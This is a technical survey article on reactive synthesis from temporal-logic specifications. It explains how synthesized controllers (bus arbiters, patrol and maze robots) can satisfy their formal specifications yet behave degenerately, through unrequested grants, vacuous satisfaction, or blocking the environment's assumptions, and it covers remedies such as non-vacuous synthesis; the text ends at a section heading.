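# Degenerate and unintended behaviour of controllers that satisfy their synthesis specification

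## Temporal-logic synthesis and why it returns one correct controller among many

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a logical specification. An engineer writes a formula stating what the controller must do, and a tool searches for a finite-state machine or circuit that satisfies it. If the tool finds one, every run satisfies the formula, whatever inputs arrive. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in the 1950s, but working tools came much later. In *Reactive Synthesis*, Finkbeiner and Klein (2018) cite the arbiter for the AMBA AHB bus as a practical success. The bus is an open industrial standard for communication between the functional blocks on a single chip.

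Synthesis guarantees only that a controller satisfies the formula it was built from. A degenerate controller satisfies its whole specification but behaves in a way that its designer would reject on seeing it. For example, it may grant permissions that nobody requested, or stop working permanently after one unexpected input.

### Runs, formulas and machines

A reactive system interacts with its surroundings, called the environment, in an endless series of time steps. At each step, the environment sets the inputs and the controller responds by setting the outputs. A run is the resulting infinite sequence of inputs and outputs.

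The standard example is an arbiter for two clients that share one resource, such as a communication bus. Client 1 raises the signal r₁ to request the resource, and the arbiter raises g₁ to grant it. For client 2, the corresponding signals are r₂ and g₂. The requests are the arbiter's inputs and the grants are its outputs.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes runs by adding a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies". X p holds at a step if p holds at the next step. F p ("eventually") holds if p holds now or at some later step. G p ("always") holds if p holds now and at every later step. p U q ("until") holds if q comes now or later and p holds at every step before it. p W q ("weak until") is the same, except that q may never come, provided p then holds for ever. With these, three short formulas specify the arbiter:

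- G(r₁ → F g₁): every request from client 1 eventually gets a grant.
- G(r₂ → F g₂): the same for client 2.
- G(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂): the two grants never occur together.

"Eventually" includes the present step, so a grant in the same step as a request satisfies it. One grant also satisfies all earlier requests from that client.

The usual form of the finished controller is a Mealy machine. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, and two rules: one gives the output for each combination of state and input, the other gives the next state. A machine satisfies a formula if every run it can produce does. Here is a careful arbiter with three states, which grants only when a request is open:

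| State | No request | r₁ only | r₂ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | no grant; stay | g₁; stay | g₂; stay | g₁; go to "2 waiting" |
| 1 waiting | g₁; go to idle | g₁; go to idle | g₁; go to "2 waiting" | g₁; go to "2 waiting" |
| 2 waiting | g₂; go to idle | g₂; go to "1 waiting" | g₂; go to idle | g₂; go to "1 waiting" |

### Synthesis as a game

Synthesis searches for a machine that satisfies a formula, whereas model checking checks an existing machine against one. The classic synthesis method treats the search as a game between the environment and the controller. The environment picks inputs to try to make the run violate the formula, and the controller picks outputs to try to make the run satisfy it. A strategy fixes the controller's next output for every possible history, and it is winning if the formula holds for every sequence of inputs. In *The Challenges in Specifying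 and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) describe an implementation as a winning strategy for the system player, which is the controller here. A specification is realizable if such a strategy exists.

The algorithm first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, which reads a run step by step and accepts it exactly when it satisfies the formula. Each state of the automaton has a number, and the automaton accepts a run if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even (the parity condition). The algorithm then splits every step into an input move and an output move, which gives a finite game graph, and computes the positions from which the controller can force acceptance. If the starting position is among them, the tool extracts a winning strategy. This strategy depends only on the current position in the graph,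 so a finite-state machine can implement it. The translation is the main computational bottleneck because the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete.

A specification can be satisfiable but unrealizable. Kress-Gazit and Torfah give the arbiter an input a that indicates whether the resource is open, and forbid grants while a is false. Some inputs allow a run that satisfies the whole specification. But the environment can send one request and then keep a false forever, in which case no controller can grant the request without violating the specification. They describe a repair that adds the assumption GF a, meaning that the resource is open infinitely often, so the controller can wait until it opens.

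A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Mutual exclusion is a safety property, and a violation occurs at a specific step, when both grants are on. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as the two response formulas do. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because however long a client has waited, the grant may still come.

### Assumptions, guarantees and the three ways to succeed

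Most specifications of any size have the form "assumptions → guarantees". The assumptions describe how the engineer expects the environment to behave, and the guarantees say what the controller must then ensure. The arrow is ordinary logical implication:

| Assumptions | Guarantees | "Assumptions → guarantees" |
|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | true |
| hold | fail | false |
| fail | hold | true |
| fail | fail | true |

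Three of the four cases count equally as wins in the game. The engineer had the first row in mind, but a controller that ends up in the last row also wins. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares the controller to a coach who promises the club's owners a win on condition that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by trying to win the match, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

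They list four goals for a system: be correct when the assumptions hold, do as well as possible when they fail, keep trying when success depends on a helpful environment, and help the environment satisfy its assumptions if possible. They argue that standard LTL synthesis meets only the first.

Because full LTL is so expensive, many tools work with a fragment called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. A specification in it has a fixed shape, with three kinds of condition on each side of the arrow:

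(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘˢ)

The superscript e marks the environment and s the system. θ constrains the first step, ρ constrains every step (the safety part), and each J is a condition that must hold infinitely often (the liveness part, which GR(1) authors call justice). The arbiter's response formulas fit this form only after adding a bit w₁ that is true while client 1 has an open request, together with the guarantee GF ¬w₁. According to *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language built on GR(1), the fragment covers most of the well-known patterns that engineers use in LTL specifications. Restricting specifications to this fragment makes synthesis faster. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) gives the running time as O(nm|Σ|²), where n and m count the "infinitely often" conditions on the two sides and |Σ| is the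 number of possible valuations of all the variables. |Σ| still doubles with each added Boolean variable. GR(1) tools also use a slightly stricter meaning of the arrow for safety conditions than the one in the table above, which removes some unwanted behaviour but not all of it.

### Why the specification leaves the choice open

A formula separates the machines that satisfy it from those that do not, but it does not rank the satisfying machines. Occasionally a formula leaves almost no choice of behaviour. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) gives the example G(r ↔ X g), which requires a grant exactly one step after each request and at no other time, so the inputs determine every output after the first step.

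The arbiter's three formulas, at the other extreme, leave open which client goes first when both ask at once, how long a client may wait, and what the grants should do when nobody has asked. Kress-Gazit and Torfah show one possible result that gives client 1 priority, and they point out that this priority came from the synthesis tool, not the specification. The same is true of the grants at the first step. Another procedure could have filled these gaps differently and produced an equally correct controller.

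The game solver inside SemML, the tool that Křetínský and colleagues describe, returns a set of choices for each state, any of which is correct. With liveness requirements, though, a tool may be unable to return the whole set of winning strategies for the engineer to pick from, because there may be no most general solution. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) describes this possible lack of a most general solution as well known. In the arbiter example, granting after one step is correct, and so is granting after ten or a thousand. A rule that permits all of these must permit waiting at every step, so it also permits never granting.

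Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) observe in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* that specifying preferences matters more for synthesis than for hand-written code, because synthesis has no other way to enforce them. A programmer writing an arbiter by hand knows without being told that it should issue grants only in response to requests, but a synthesis tool works only from the formula.

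### What decides the choice in practice

Many published synthesis methods choose among correct machines by size. Bounded synthesis, the clearest example, looks for a correct machine with the fewest states. The engineer or the tool fixes a number n and writes a propositional constraint that describes an unknown machine with n states. The constraint also includes numerical labels that certify correctness by bounding how often a run of the machine can pass through the marked states of an automaton for the negated specification. A satisfiability solver then either finds values for the variables that define a correct machine or proves that no such values exist. If none exist, the search repeats with n increased by one.

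For the arbiter, the search finds no solution with one state. A one-state machine has no memory, so it gives the same answer every time both clients ask together, and if both ask at every step, one of them waits forever. Two states are enough to satisfy the formula. A machine that grants only on request needs three, because it has to distinguish between nobody waiting, client 1 waiting and client 2 waiting. The formula doesn't require the arbiter to remember who asked, so the search stops at two states and never reaches such a machine.

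There is more than one two-state solution. Finkbeiner and Klein draw one that keeps granting to the same client until the other asks, and then switches. Its state graph has four cycles. When they also minimised the number of cycles, a measure of structural complexity, they got a two-state machine with a single cycle. It alternates grants between the two clients, "completely ignoring the requests". This machine is correct, since each client gets a grant every second step and the two grants never coincide. They remark that it may not be the best choice for a given application, but that it is certainly the smallest.

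A synthesis tool has produced the same arbiter. *Bounded Synthesis of Reactive Programs* (Gerstacker, Klein and Finkbeiner, 2018) describes a prototype that searches for short programs instead of small state machines. For the paper's two-bit arbiter benchmark, the prototype produced a loop that never uses the requests. Its two assignments copy the second grant into the first and then invert the second.

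Size matters again when the tool turns a strategy into hardware. A loose specification leaves several valid outputs for some combinations of state and input, and *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (2022) explains that the way a tool chooses among them affects how far the machine will shrink. *Practical Synthesis of Reactive Systems from LTL Specifications via Parity Games* (2019), on the tool Strix, gives an arbiter example. When neither client requests anything, the intermediate machine may fix g₁ at false and leave g₂ undecided, so client 2 may receive a grant it did not ask for if that makes the circuit smaller. SemML deliberately minimises the machine while the outputs are still open, because that gives it more behaviours to merge. It then settles the outputs, runs several configurations and returns the smallest result.

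SYNTCOMP, the field's annual contest, also rewards small circuits. Under its rules for 2018 to 2021, described in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022), a model checker must confirm each solution. Its quality is then scored by the number of gates, with two points for matching a reference circuit and more for beating it. A circuit needs gates to read an input and storage to remember it, so a smaller circuit may well not read or remember inputs unless the formula forces it to. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe a similar effect when assumptions are broken. Once both clients have raised requests that the specification assumed would never coincide, the implication is true whatever follows, so optimising for circuit size may produce a controller that drops all later requests.

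Size is still a reasonable criterion. For one component of the AMBA bus controller, the game-based method produced a machine with 14 states and 61 cycles, bounded synthesis produced one with 7 states and 19 cycles, and the version that also limits cycles produced one with 7 states and 7 cycles. An engineer is far more likely to understand the last. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, reports a general consensus that simple strategies are better because they are easier to conceive and cheaper to produce and maintain, though he argues that the usual measure of simplicity is partly a side-effect of writing strategies as Mealy machines. When the specification determines the behaviour, the smallest machine is a good one. Problems arise only in what the specification leaves open, where minimisation favours machines that ignore their inputs. Dropping minimisation would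 not solve this, because a solver that does not minimise size could still return the two-state arbiter that parks its grant with one client, which is also correct.

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) uses a large language model to write the circuit in the hardware language Verilog, and a model checker either proves it correct or returns a counterexample for repair. With two rounds of repair, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of the 1,586 benchmarks from the 2025 competition, while the winning dedicated tool had solved 1,297. The checker would accept either the alternating arbiter or the careful one, so the language model determines any behaviour that the specification leaves open. Its choices could plausibly be closer to a human engineer's, since such models learn from human designs, but the score counts only correct circuits and does not test this.

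### What a degenerate controller is, and what it is not

A degenerate controller satisfies its formal specification but behaves in a way its designer would reject on seeing it. Three other kinds of failure are easy to confuse with this one.

A degenerate controller satisfies the formula, so it passes the model checker. This distinguishes it from a machine that violates the formula because of a bug in the synthesis tool, which a model checker can detect.

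A specification that requires too much is unrealizable, and the synthesis tool reports this, often with a strategy by which the environment defeats every controller. Degenerate behaviour usually comes from a specification that requires too little. Kress-Gazit and Torfah consider this mistake harder to detect, because the tool finishes normally and does not show how it filled the gaps. They call a specification complete if every implementation that satisfies it is correct with respect to the user's intent, and add that this cannot be defined formally because the intent is not part of the formula.

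The last is an engineer's wrong model of the environment. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) deals with controllers that encounter behaviour their assumptions did not cover, at which point the guarantees lapse. Even an ideal controller might fail in that case. A wrong model and degenerate behaviour do occur together in practice. The controller is not to blame if a broken assumption makes the guarantees impossible to keep, but if it could still have kept them and stops doing so, its behaviour is degenerate as well.

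A gap remains between the formula and the intent. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), a method for building controllers from requirements in ordinary language, measures that gap by recording a loss whenever it issues a controller based on a specification that does not imply the intended specification. This condition is slightly broader than degeneracy, because a formula that fails to imply the intent admits some unwanted run, but the controller the tool selects may never produce it. An engineer can write the loose arbiter specification, receive the careful machine, and not learn that anything was missing until another tool, or a new version of the same one, returns a different controller.

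Degenerate behaviour takes four main forms, and a single controller can show more than one of them.

| Kind | What the controller does | What in the specification allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted responses | Grants by rota or continuously, whether or not anyone has asked | "Request implies eventual grant" places no limit on grants without a request |
| Blocking the environment | Acts, or refuses to act, so that the environment cannot keep its assumptions | The implication is true whenever the assumptions fail, whoever caused the failure |
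| Giving up | Stops serving after an assumption has failed, although it could continue | After the failure, every further behaviour satisfies the implication |
| Delay | Answers as late as the formula permits | "Eventually" sets no deadline, and a fixed deadline gives no credit for being early |

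## Controllers that answer without being asked

The formula G(r → F g) fails only if some request has no grant at or after it. If a controller grants infinitely often, F g holds at every step, so the formula holds whatever the requests are. With one client, a single-state machine that always grants is therefore correct. With two clients, mutual exclusion rules out a permanent grant to both, but the alternating arbiter from the previous section is correct for the same reason.

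The formula requires a grant after every request, but not a request before every grant. Someone reading "every request is eventually granted" easily assumes both, because in ordinary speech a grant answers a request. Kress-Gazit and Torfah comment that the alternating arbiter's unrequested grants are not necessarily what the user intended. Such grants can also do harm, since an arbiter that rotates among twenty clients can make one of them wait nineteen steps for a resource that nobody else wants.

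Adding requirements does not help unless they tie grants to requests. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) gives an arbiter specification that also forbids grants in two consecutive steps, to give the granting process a break. The synthesis tool Strix returns a machine that still ignores the requests, and the paper's own tool returns a similar machine when given only the formulas. To convey intent that the formulas lack, the user can also give the paper's tool example runs, such as one that favours client 1 when both clients ask just after client 0's grant. The tool generalises these examples into a machine.

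### When the controller sets the trigger

G(r → F g) also holds on every run in which r never occurs. An arbiter cannot bring this about, because the clients set r. But many specifications contain implications whose left side is an output. Suppose a warehouse robot's controller decides when to pick up an item, and the specification includes G(pick → F deliver), which requires an eventual delivery after every pick-up. A robot that never picks anything up satisfies this formula.

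The rotating arbiter satisfies its implication by always making the right side true, while the idle robot satisfies its own by making the left side false. In both cases, the other side has no effect on whether the formula holds.

### Vacuous satisfaction and interesting witnesses

Researchers studied this problem in model checking before anyone studied it in synthesis. A model checker that rejects a system produces a counterexample that an engineer can inspect, but most tools produce no evidence when they accept one, even though the acceptance may be due to a mistake in the system or the formula. Beer and colleagues developed an automatic test for such cases, limited to a small class of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi generalised it to a much larger class and to every part of a formula in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003). In one of their examples, nobody ever sends a request,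 so "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds vacuously.

The test replaces one part of the formula with the constant that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. It replaces a proposition with false if making the proposition true can only help satisfy the formula (positive polarity), and with true if making it true can only hurt (negative polarity). The resulting stronger formula is usually written φ[ψ ← ⊥], where φ is the original formula and ψ is the replaced part. If the machine also satisfies the stronger formula, it satisfies φ vacuously with respect to ψ. Kupferman and Vardi proved that it is enough to test the atomic propositions or their negations, so larger subformulas don't need to be tested.

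In G(r → F g), the request r has negative polarity and the grant g has positive polarity:

| Replacement | Stronger formula | Who satisfies it | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| r becomes true | GF g | A machine that grants for ever, whatever the inputs | FG ¬g: from some step on, no grants |
| g becomes false | G ¬r | A system in which requests never occur | F r: a request occurs |

A run that violates a stronger formula is called an interesting witness, because it shows that the replaced part matters. For r, a witness is a run in which grants eventually stop. If the machine is correct, requests must also eventually stop in that run, since a request after the last grant would go unanswered. The careful arbiter from the previous section has such a run, because it never grants if no request ever arrives, but the alternating arbiter has none.

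Which row of the table is useful depends on who controls r. For an arbiter, the second row is useless because no controller can prevent requests, so every machine has some run in which a request occurs. For the robot, the corresponding witness is a run in which it picks something up, and requiring such a run rules out the idle machine. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues point out in *Vacuity in synthesis* (2021) that earlier definitions ignored the division into inputs and outputs because it doesn't matter in model checking, but it does matter in synthesis.

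### Why LTL cannot require a witness

The missing requirement is that the machine must have at least one run in which grants eventually stop. It cannot be added to the specification because LTL cannot express it. A machine satisfies an LTL formula if every one of its runs does, so the formula can only describe what each run must look like, and whether a particular kind of run exists depends on the whole set of runs.

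Three machines for a single client show why no formula avoids this problem. "On request" means that the machine grants in the same step as each request and at no other time.

| Machine | If the first step brings a request | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| K | Grants at every step | Grants on request |
| L | Grants on request | Grants at every step |
| P | Grants at every step | Grants at every step |

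K and L each have a run in which grants stop, and P has none. Suppose some LTL formula held for exactly the correct machines that have such a run. Every run of K and L would then satisfy it. Each run of P that begins with a request is also a run of K, and every other run of P is also a run of L. The formula would therefore hold for P too, which contradicts the assumption, so no such formula exists.

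The logic CTL* adds the missing vocabulary. It has two quantifiers over runs: A φ holds if every run satisfies φ, and E φ holds if at least one run does. Non-vacuous satisfaction then becomes a single requirement, with one E for each part ψ₁, …, ψₙ that the test replaces:

A φ ∧ E ¬φ[ψ₁ ← ⊥] ∧ … ∧ E ¬φ[ψₙ ← ⊥]

### Non-vacuous bounded synthesis

Bloem, Chockler, Ebrahimi and Strichman built this requirement into bounded synthesis in 2017 and extended the work in the 2021 journal article. They conjecture that a machine that satisfies its specification non-vacuously is more likely to be close to the user's intent, but experience from model checking gives some reason for caution. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers reportedly do not regard every vacuity found in practical applications as a problem. A designer might want a fixed rota if predictable timing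 matters more than short waits.

Their tool extends the synthesizer PARTY. It keeps the numerical labels that ordinary bounded synthesis uses to certify that every run satisfies φ, and adds others to certify that some run is a witness.

For the universal part, the tool pairs each machine state with each state of the automaton for ¬φ. A run that violates φ passes through marked states of this automaton infinitely often. The solver must assign each reachable pair a number that never decreases along a run and increases after every marked state. A loop through a marked state would need a number larger than itself, so if the solver finds valid numbers, no run of the machine violates φ.

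For each witness, the tool builds an automaton that accepts the runs satisfying ¬φ[ψ ← ⊥], and the solver selects a path through the pairs, including the starting pair. Each step must lead to a pair with a strictly smaller number, unless the current pair's automaton state is accepting, in which case the next pair may have any number. The numbers cannot fall forever, so the path must reach accepting states infinitely often and therefore corresponds to a real witness. In *Bounded Synthesis for Streett, Rabin, and CTL∗*, Khalimov and Bloem use labels for existential and universal properties to extend bounded synthesis to all of CTL*.

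The extra constraints leave the asymptotic complexity unchanged, but they slow synthesis considerably in practice. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues ran ordinary and non-vacuous bounded synthesis on 164 benchmark specifications with a 60-minute limit. The ordinary version solved 85 realizable specifications. On these, the non-vacuous version's running time was within a factor of two for 27, 2 to 17 times as long for 34, and 20 to 1,000 times as long for 21. It ran out of time on the remaining 3.

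### From one witness to as many as possible

The running example in *Vacuity in synthesis* is the two-client arbiter with the three formulas from the previous section. The tool produces Moore machines, in which the output depends only on the current state. Its smallest solution, M₀, has two states with one grant each. It satisfies both GF g₁ and GF g₂, so it is vacuous with respect to both requests.

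Requiring a witness for each request produces the arbiter M₁. One of its runs, in which it grants only to client 2, is a witness for r₁. Another, in which it grants to client 2 once and then to client 1 for ever, is a witness for r₂. M₁ therefore passes the vacuity test, although it grants at every step of both runs. If neither client ever makes a request, M₁ still keeps granting to client 2, much like the two-state arbiter that grants to one client until the other makes a request.

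Requiring only one witness per request is a weak demand, so the method also compares machines by their sets of witnesses. For each witness formula, a correct machine has a set of input sequences on which its run satisfies that formula. A machine N is at least as good as a machine M if, for every witness formula, N's set contains M's set. N is strictly less vacuous if at least one of its sets is also larger. In the arbiter example, a strictly less vacuous N stops granting to a client on every input sequence where M does, and on some others too.

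To improve on a machine M, the tool runs M and an unknown machine N side by side on the same inputs. It looks for an N that is correct, has a witness wherever M has one, and has a witness on at least one input sequence where M has none. This search again combines A and E requirements, so the same solver can handle it. The tool then replaces M with N and repeats the search until no improvement exists within the allowed number of states. The user can stop there or raise the limit. Each round adds variables, and solving time grows exponentially with their number, so the problem can eventually become too hard to solve.

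With a limit of four states, the tool finds M₂. If either client eventually stops making requests, M₂ eventually stops granting to it. No correct machine of any size is less vacuous, because a correct arbiter can permanently stop granting to a client only if that client stops making requests.

### What the ordering misses

A least-vacuous machine can still grant without a request. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues show this with two such machines for G(r → F g). On an input with no requests, one never grants, while the other grants once in the first step and then stops. The witness formula FG ¬g does not distinguish them, because it requires only that grants eventually stop.

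Even a machine that responds to each request with a hundred grants and then stops until the next request is least vacuous, although ninety-nine of every hundred grants may be unnecessary. On every input sequence with finitely many requests, its grants eventually stop, so it has all the witnesses that any correct machine can have. On an input sequence with infinitely many requests, every correct machine must grant infinitely often, so none has a witness there and the ordering does not compare their grants.

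Some specifications have no single best machine. One of the paper's examples has one input, r, and two grants, g₁ and g₂. If r is true at the first step, both grants must be on at the second. If r is false, at least one must be on, so a machine can leave out only one of them. A machine that leaves out g₁ has a witness that a machine leaving out g₂ lacks, and vice versa, so neither is better. No Moore machine has both witnesses, so the specification becomes unrealizable if the engineer requires a witness for each request formula, as the basic form of non-vacuous synthesis does.

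For other specifications the improvements never end. The formula (G r) → (F g) requires an eventual grant if the request stays on for ever, and the useful witnesses are runs with no grant at all. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues describe a family of machines M₀, M₁, M₂, … (not the arbiters above), in which Mₖ has k + 3 states. Mₖ never grants if the request drops within the first k steps, and grants otherwise. Mₖ₊₁ waits one step longer and so avoids granting on one more kind of input, which makes it strictly less vacuous than Mₖ. The family therefore has no best machine, because a machine that waits longer always avoids more unnecessary grants, but it also answers less promptly.

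### Three arbiters with missing requirements

A tool cannot measure closeness to the user's intent directly, so Bloem, Chockler and colleagues deleted some requirements from three complete arbiter specifications and checked whether non-vacuous synthesis would still produce a machine that satisfied the original specifications.

| Arbiter | Intended behaviour | What they deleted | Iterations needed |
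|---|---|---|---|
| "Next" | Grants one step after a request and at no other time, assuming that the clients never ask together | The ban on grants at other times | 3 |
| "Full" | Grants every request eventually and never unnecessarily | The ban on unnecessary grants | 4 |
| "Pnueli" | Raises a grant after a request and holds it while the request stays on, then withdraws it | The requirement to withdraw the grant | 1 |

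In all three cases, the final machine satisfied the full original specification but differed from the machine synthesized from that specification. For the "Pnueli" arbiter, the machine from the incomplete specification was less vacuous than the one that the earlier version of PARTY had built from the complete specification.

The result is encouraging, but the test suited the method. Each deletion removed a limit on grants, and the ordering ranks controllers higher for limiting grants. If the deleted requirement had been mutual exclusion, nothing in the method would have favoured restoring it. An arbiter that grants to both clients at once whenever both ask would satisfy the remaining specification and be as non-vacuous as any other. The limit on the number of states probably helped too, since a small machine has few states with which to count out surplus grants.

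The experiment also covered only three small arbiters, which is a narrow basis for any claim about intent. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues stress that non-vacuous synthesis is not guaranteed to recover the original specification in general. They did not run a user study because, they explain, nobody in industry writes specifications of real systems for synthesis. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that non-vacuous synthesis can sometimes compensate when an engineer forgets to forbid unnecessary responses.

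### Forbidding the grants by hand

An engineer who notices the problem can simply forbid it. For each client, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues give the following addition in their 2009 paper on quantitative objectives:

(¬g W r) ∧ G(g → X(¬g W r))

The left part forbids any grant before the first request. After each grant, the right part forbids another until a new request arrives. Both are ordinary LTL and apply to every run, so they exclude far more than the vacuity test does. The alternating arbiter violates the left part as soon as it gives a grant to a client that has not yet requested one. The machine that issues a hundred grants per request violates the right part at its second grant. The three-state arbiter satisfies both.

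Requirements that forbid unrequested grants are easy to forget, however, which is the problem that non-vacuous synthesis addresses. They are also hard to get right, and mistakes often make the specification unrealizable. Suppose a client needs the resource for two steps, so the specification requires every new grant to last for two. If the client sends only one request, the response formula forces a grant, and the duration rule forces the grant to continue at the next step. The rule against unrequested grants forbids that continuation, which counts as a second grant without a request. No controller can satisfy all three requirements, although each is reasonable by itself.

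Other versions of the rule avoid this clash but behave differently elsewhere. *NeuroSynt* (2024), on a solver that combines neural and symbolic methods, reproduces a benchmark for six clients described as an arbiter "where no spurious grants are allowed". Two of its formulas for each client are:

- G((g ∧ G ¬r) → F ¬g)
- G((g ∧ X(¬r ∧ ¬g)) → X(r R ¬g))

If a grant is on and no request ever comes again, the grant must eventually go off. If it goes off at a step with no request, it must stay off until a request arrives. A grant can therefore last several steps. The operator R ("release") requires ¬g to hold up to and including the step at which r arrives, whereas ¬g W r allows a grant at that step. After such a pause, the version with R makes the arbiter wait one step before answering, while the version with W lets it answer at once, so an engineer who copies either version is also choosing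 a response time, probably without meaning to.

Even a correctly written rule against unrequested grants constrains the implementation more than necessary and makes the specification less abstract. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, which studies how to check formulas for vacuity before a system exists, describes a general trade-off between how abstract a specification is and how much detail it gives about the system. An absolute ban forbids even an occasional harmless surplus grant that might make the controller simpler. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues prefer to require "as few unnecessary grants as possible" by giving each run a numerical reward that falls as such grants become more frequent.

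## Controllers that stop the environment from keeping its assumptions

The idle robot in the previous section satisfied an implication by keeping its left side false. A controller can satisfy a whole specification of the form "assumptions → guarantees" in the same way. The assumptions describe the environment, which the controller does not command, but the controller's outputs often limit what the environment can do. In assumption falsification, these outputs leave the environment no way to keep its assumptions, so the implication holds whether or not the controller meets the guarantees.

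In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues give a one-line example, in which the environment sends requests r and the controller sends grants g:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

There are two assumptions: requests keep coming for ever, and after each request the environment sends no other until a grant arrives. The guarantee is a grant one step after every request. The obvious controller does exactly that. A controller that never grants is also correct, because every possible environment breaks one of the assumptions:

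| Requests the environment sends | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| None | Requests keep coming |
| One | Requests keep coming |
| Two or more | No further request before a grant |

After its first request, the environment must wait for a grant before sending another. The controller never grants the request, so the environment must either stop making requests or make one too early, and either choice violates its assumptions. The guarantee fails one step after the first request, but the implication from assumptions to guarantee is true on every run.

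The never-granting controller needs only one state and reads no inputs. So does a controller that grants at every step, which satisfies the guarantee outright. Minimising size, the usual way of choosing among correct controllers, therefore cannot distinguish between the two.

### Strict implication

GR(1) tools use a stricter form of the implication from assumptions to guarantees, called strict implication, which Bloem and colleagues trace to Klein and Pnueli (2010) and to a 2012 article by Bloem, Jobstmann and others. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) defines it to mean that a controller must satisfy the guarantees on every run that satisfies all the assumptions, and must not violate a safety guarantee before the environment has violated a safety assumption.

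The second obligation rules out the never-granting controller. G(r → X g) is a safety guarantee, so its violation happens at a definite step. Suppose the environment sends one request and then stays silent. At the next step the controller has violated its guarantee, while the environment has violated no safety assumption. The environment's continued silence breaks the assumption that requests keep coming, but that is a liveness assumption, which no finite part of the run violates, so the controller still loses.

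The same strategy works again if the guarantee becomes G(r → F g), which requires a grant eventually instead of at the next step. This is a liveness guarantee, so the controller can't violate it at any particular step, and the second obligation never applies. The controller can withhold every grant, which forces the environment to break one of its assumptions. Strict implication therefore stops a controller from breaking a safety guarantee now because the environment is bound to fail later. It doesn't stop a controller from blocking the environment while keeping all its safety guarantees, which a robot can usually do by standing still.

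### Robots that block doors and passages

Ehlers and colleagues describe a robot that has to patrol two rooms connected by a door. The robot cannot do this if the door stays shut, so the specification includes a liveness assumption that the door is open infinitely often. It also includes a safety assumption that the door never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. The robot can stand just inside the closed door for ever. The door then cannot open without breaking the safety assumption, so the liveness assumption fails and the robot no longer has to patrol.

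An engineer who notices this can add an exception to the assumption that lets the door stay closed while the robot is in the way. Ehlers and colleagues object that there can be many such cases and they can be hard to find, so listing them all would defeat the purpose of synthesis. The engineer can't drop the assumption either, because the patrol is impossible without it.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example in which every assumption looks harmless. A robot shares a maze of six cells with a moving obstacle, which is really another robot:

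| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | Robot's goal | Passage | Obstacle's goal |
| **Lower row** | Obstacle's goal and starting cell | Passage | Robot's goal and starting cell |

The middle column is the only passage between the two rows, because walls separate them on the left and right. In each round, the obstacle moves by at most one cell, then the robot does the same. Neither may enter an occupied cell. The robot must visit both its goals infinitely often. The obstacle could prevent this by staying in the passage, so the specification assumes that the obstacle also visits both its own goals infinitely often, which forces it to clear the passage repeatedly.

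A sensible controller makes the robot take turns with the obstacle. The robot waits in the lower right until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then enters the lower middle cell and waits there until the obstacle reaches the upper right. The robot then moves up and across to its goal. The return journey works the same way.

The GR(1) tool slugs instead produced a controller that blocks the obstacle. If the obstacle goes up through the passage, the robot moves to the lower left cell and stays there forever, occupying one of the obstacle's goals. If the obstacle does not set off immediately, the robot parks in the passage and traps the obstacle in its corner. In both cases the obstacle cannot keep its assumption, so the robot satisfies its specification without ever reaching the upper left. Majumdar and colleagues report that slugs and similar tools regularly produce such controllers.

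The environment may also include a person. In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer describe a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to those the pilot applies. It guarantees little jitter, assuming the pilot's inputs are well behaved, but those inputs depend partly on the forces it adds. The stabiliser could therefore push the pilot into breaking the assumption and still satisfy its specification.

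### When blocking is legitimate

Whether falsifying an assumption is a fault depends on what the environment is. Bloem and colleagues concede that the never-granting controller may be what the designer intended if the environment is purely adversarial. For example, a guard robot's specification might assume that an intruder keeps moving from room to room. Trapping the intruder in one room would break that assumption, but the robot's owner would want this outcome.

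They answer that most environments are not like this. Engineers build large systems in parts, and the "environment" of one part is mostly the other parts, whose specifications appear as its assumptions. A component that forces other parts to break their specifications makes the whole system incorrect. For such cases they propose a cooperative ranking of outcomes. The best is that assumptions and guarantees both hold, followed by guarantees alone and then assumptions alone. The worst is that both fail, as happens when the robot parks in the lower left of the maze.

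The reply about adversaries is also weakened by the fact that an engineer who wants the intruder trapped can make that a guarantee, and the tool will then look for a controller that achieves it. An assumption normally records what the engineer expects to happen anyway. The reply still has some merit where blocking is the only way to win, because a rule against blocking then makes the specification unrealizable and excludes a controller that would be usable against a real opponent.

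### How the algorithm comes to choose blocking

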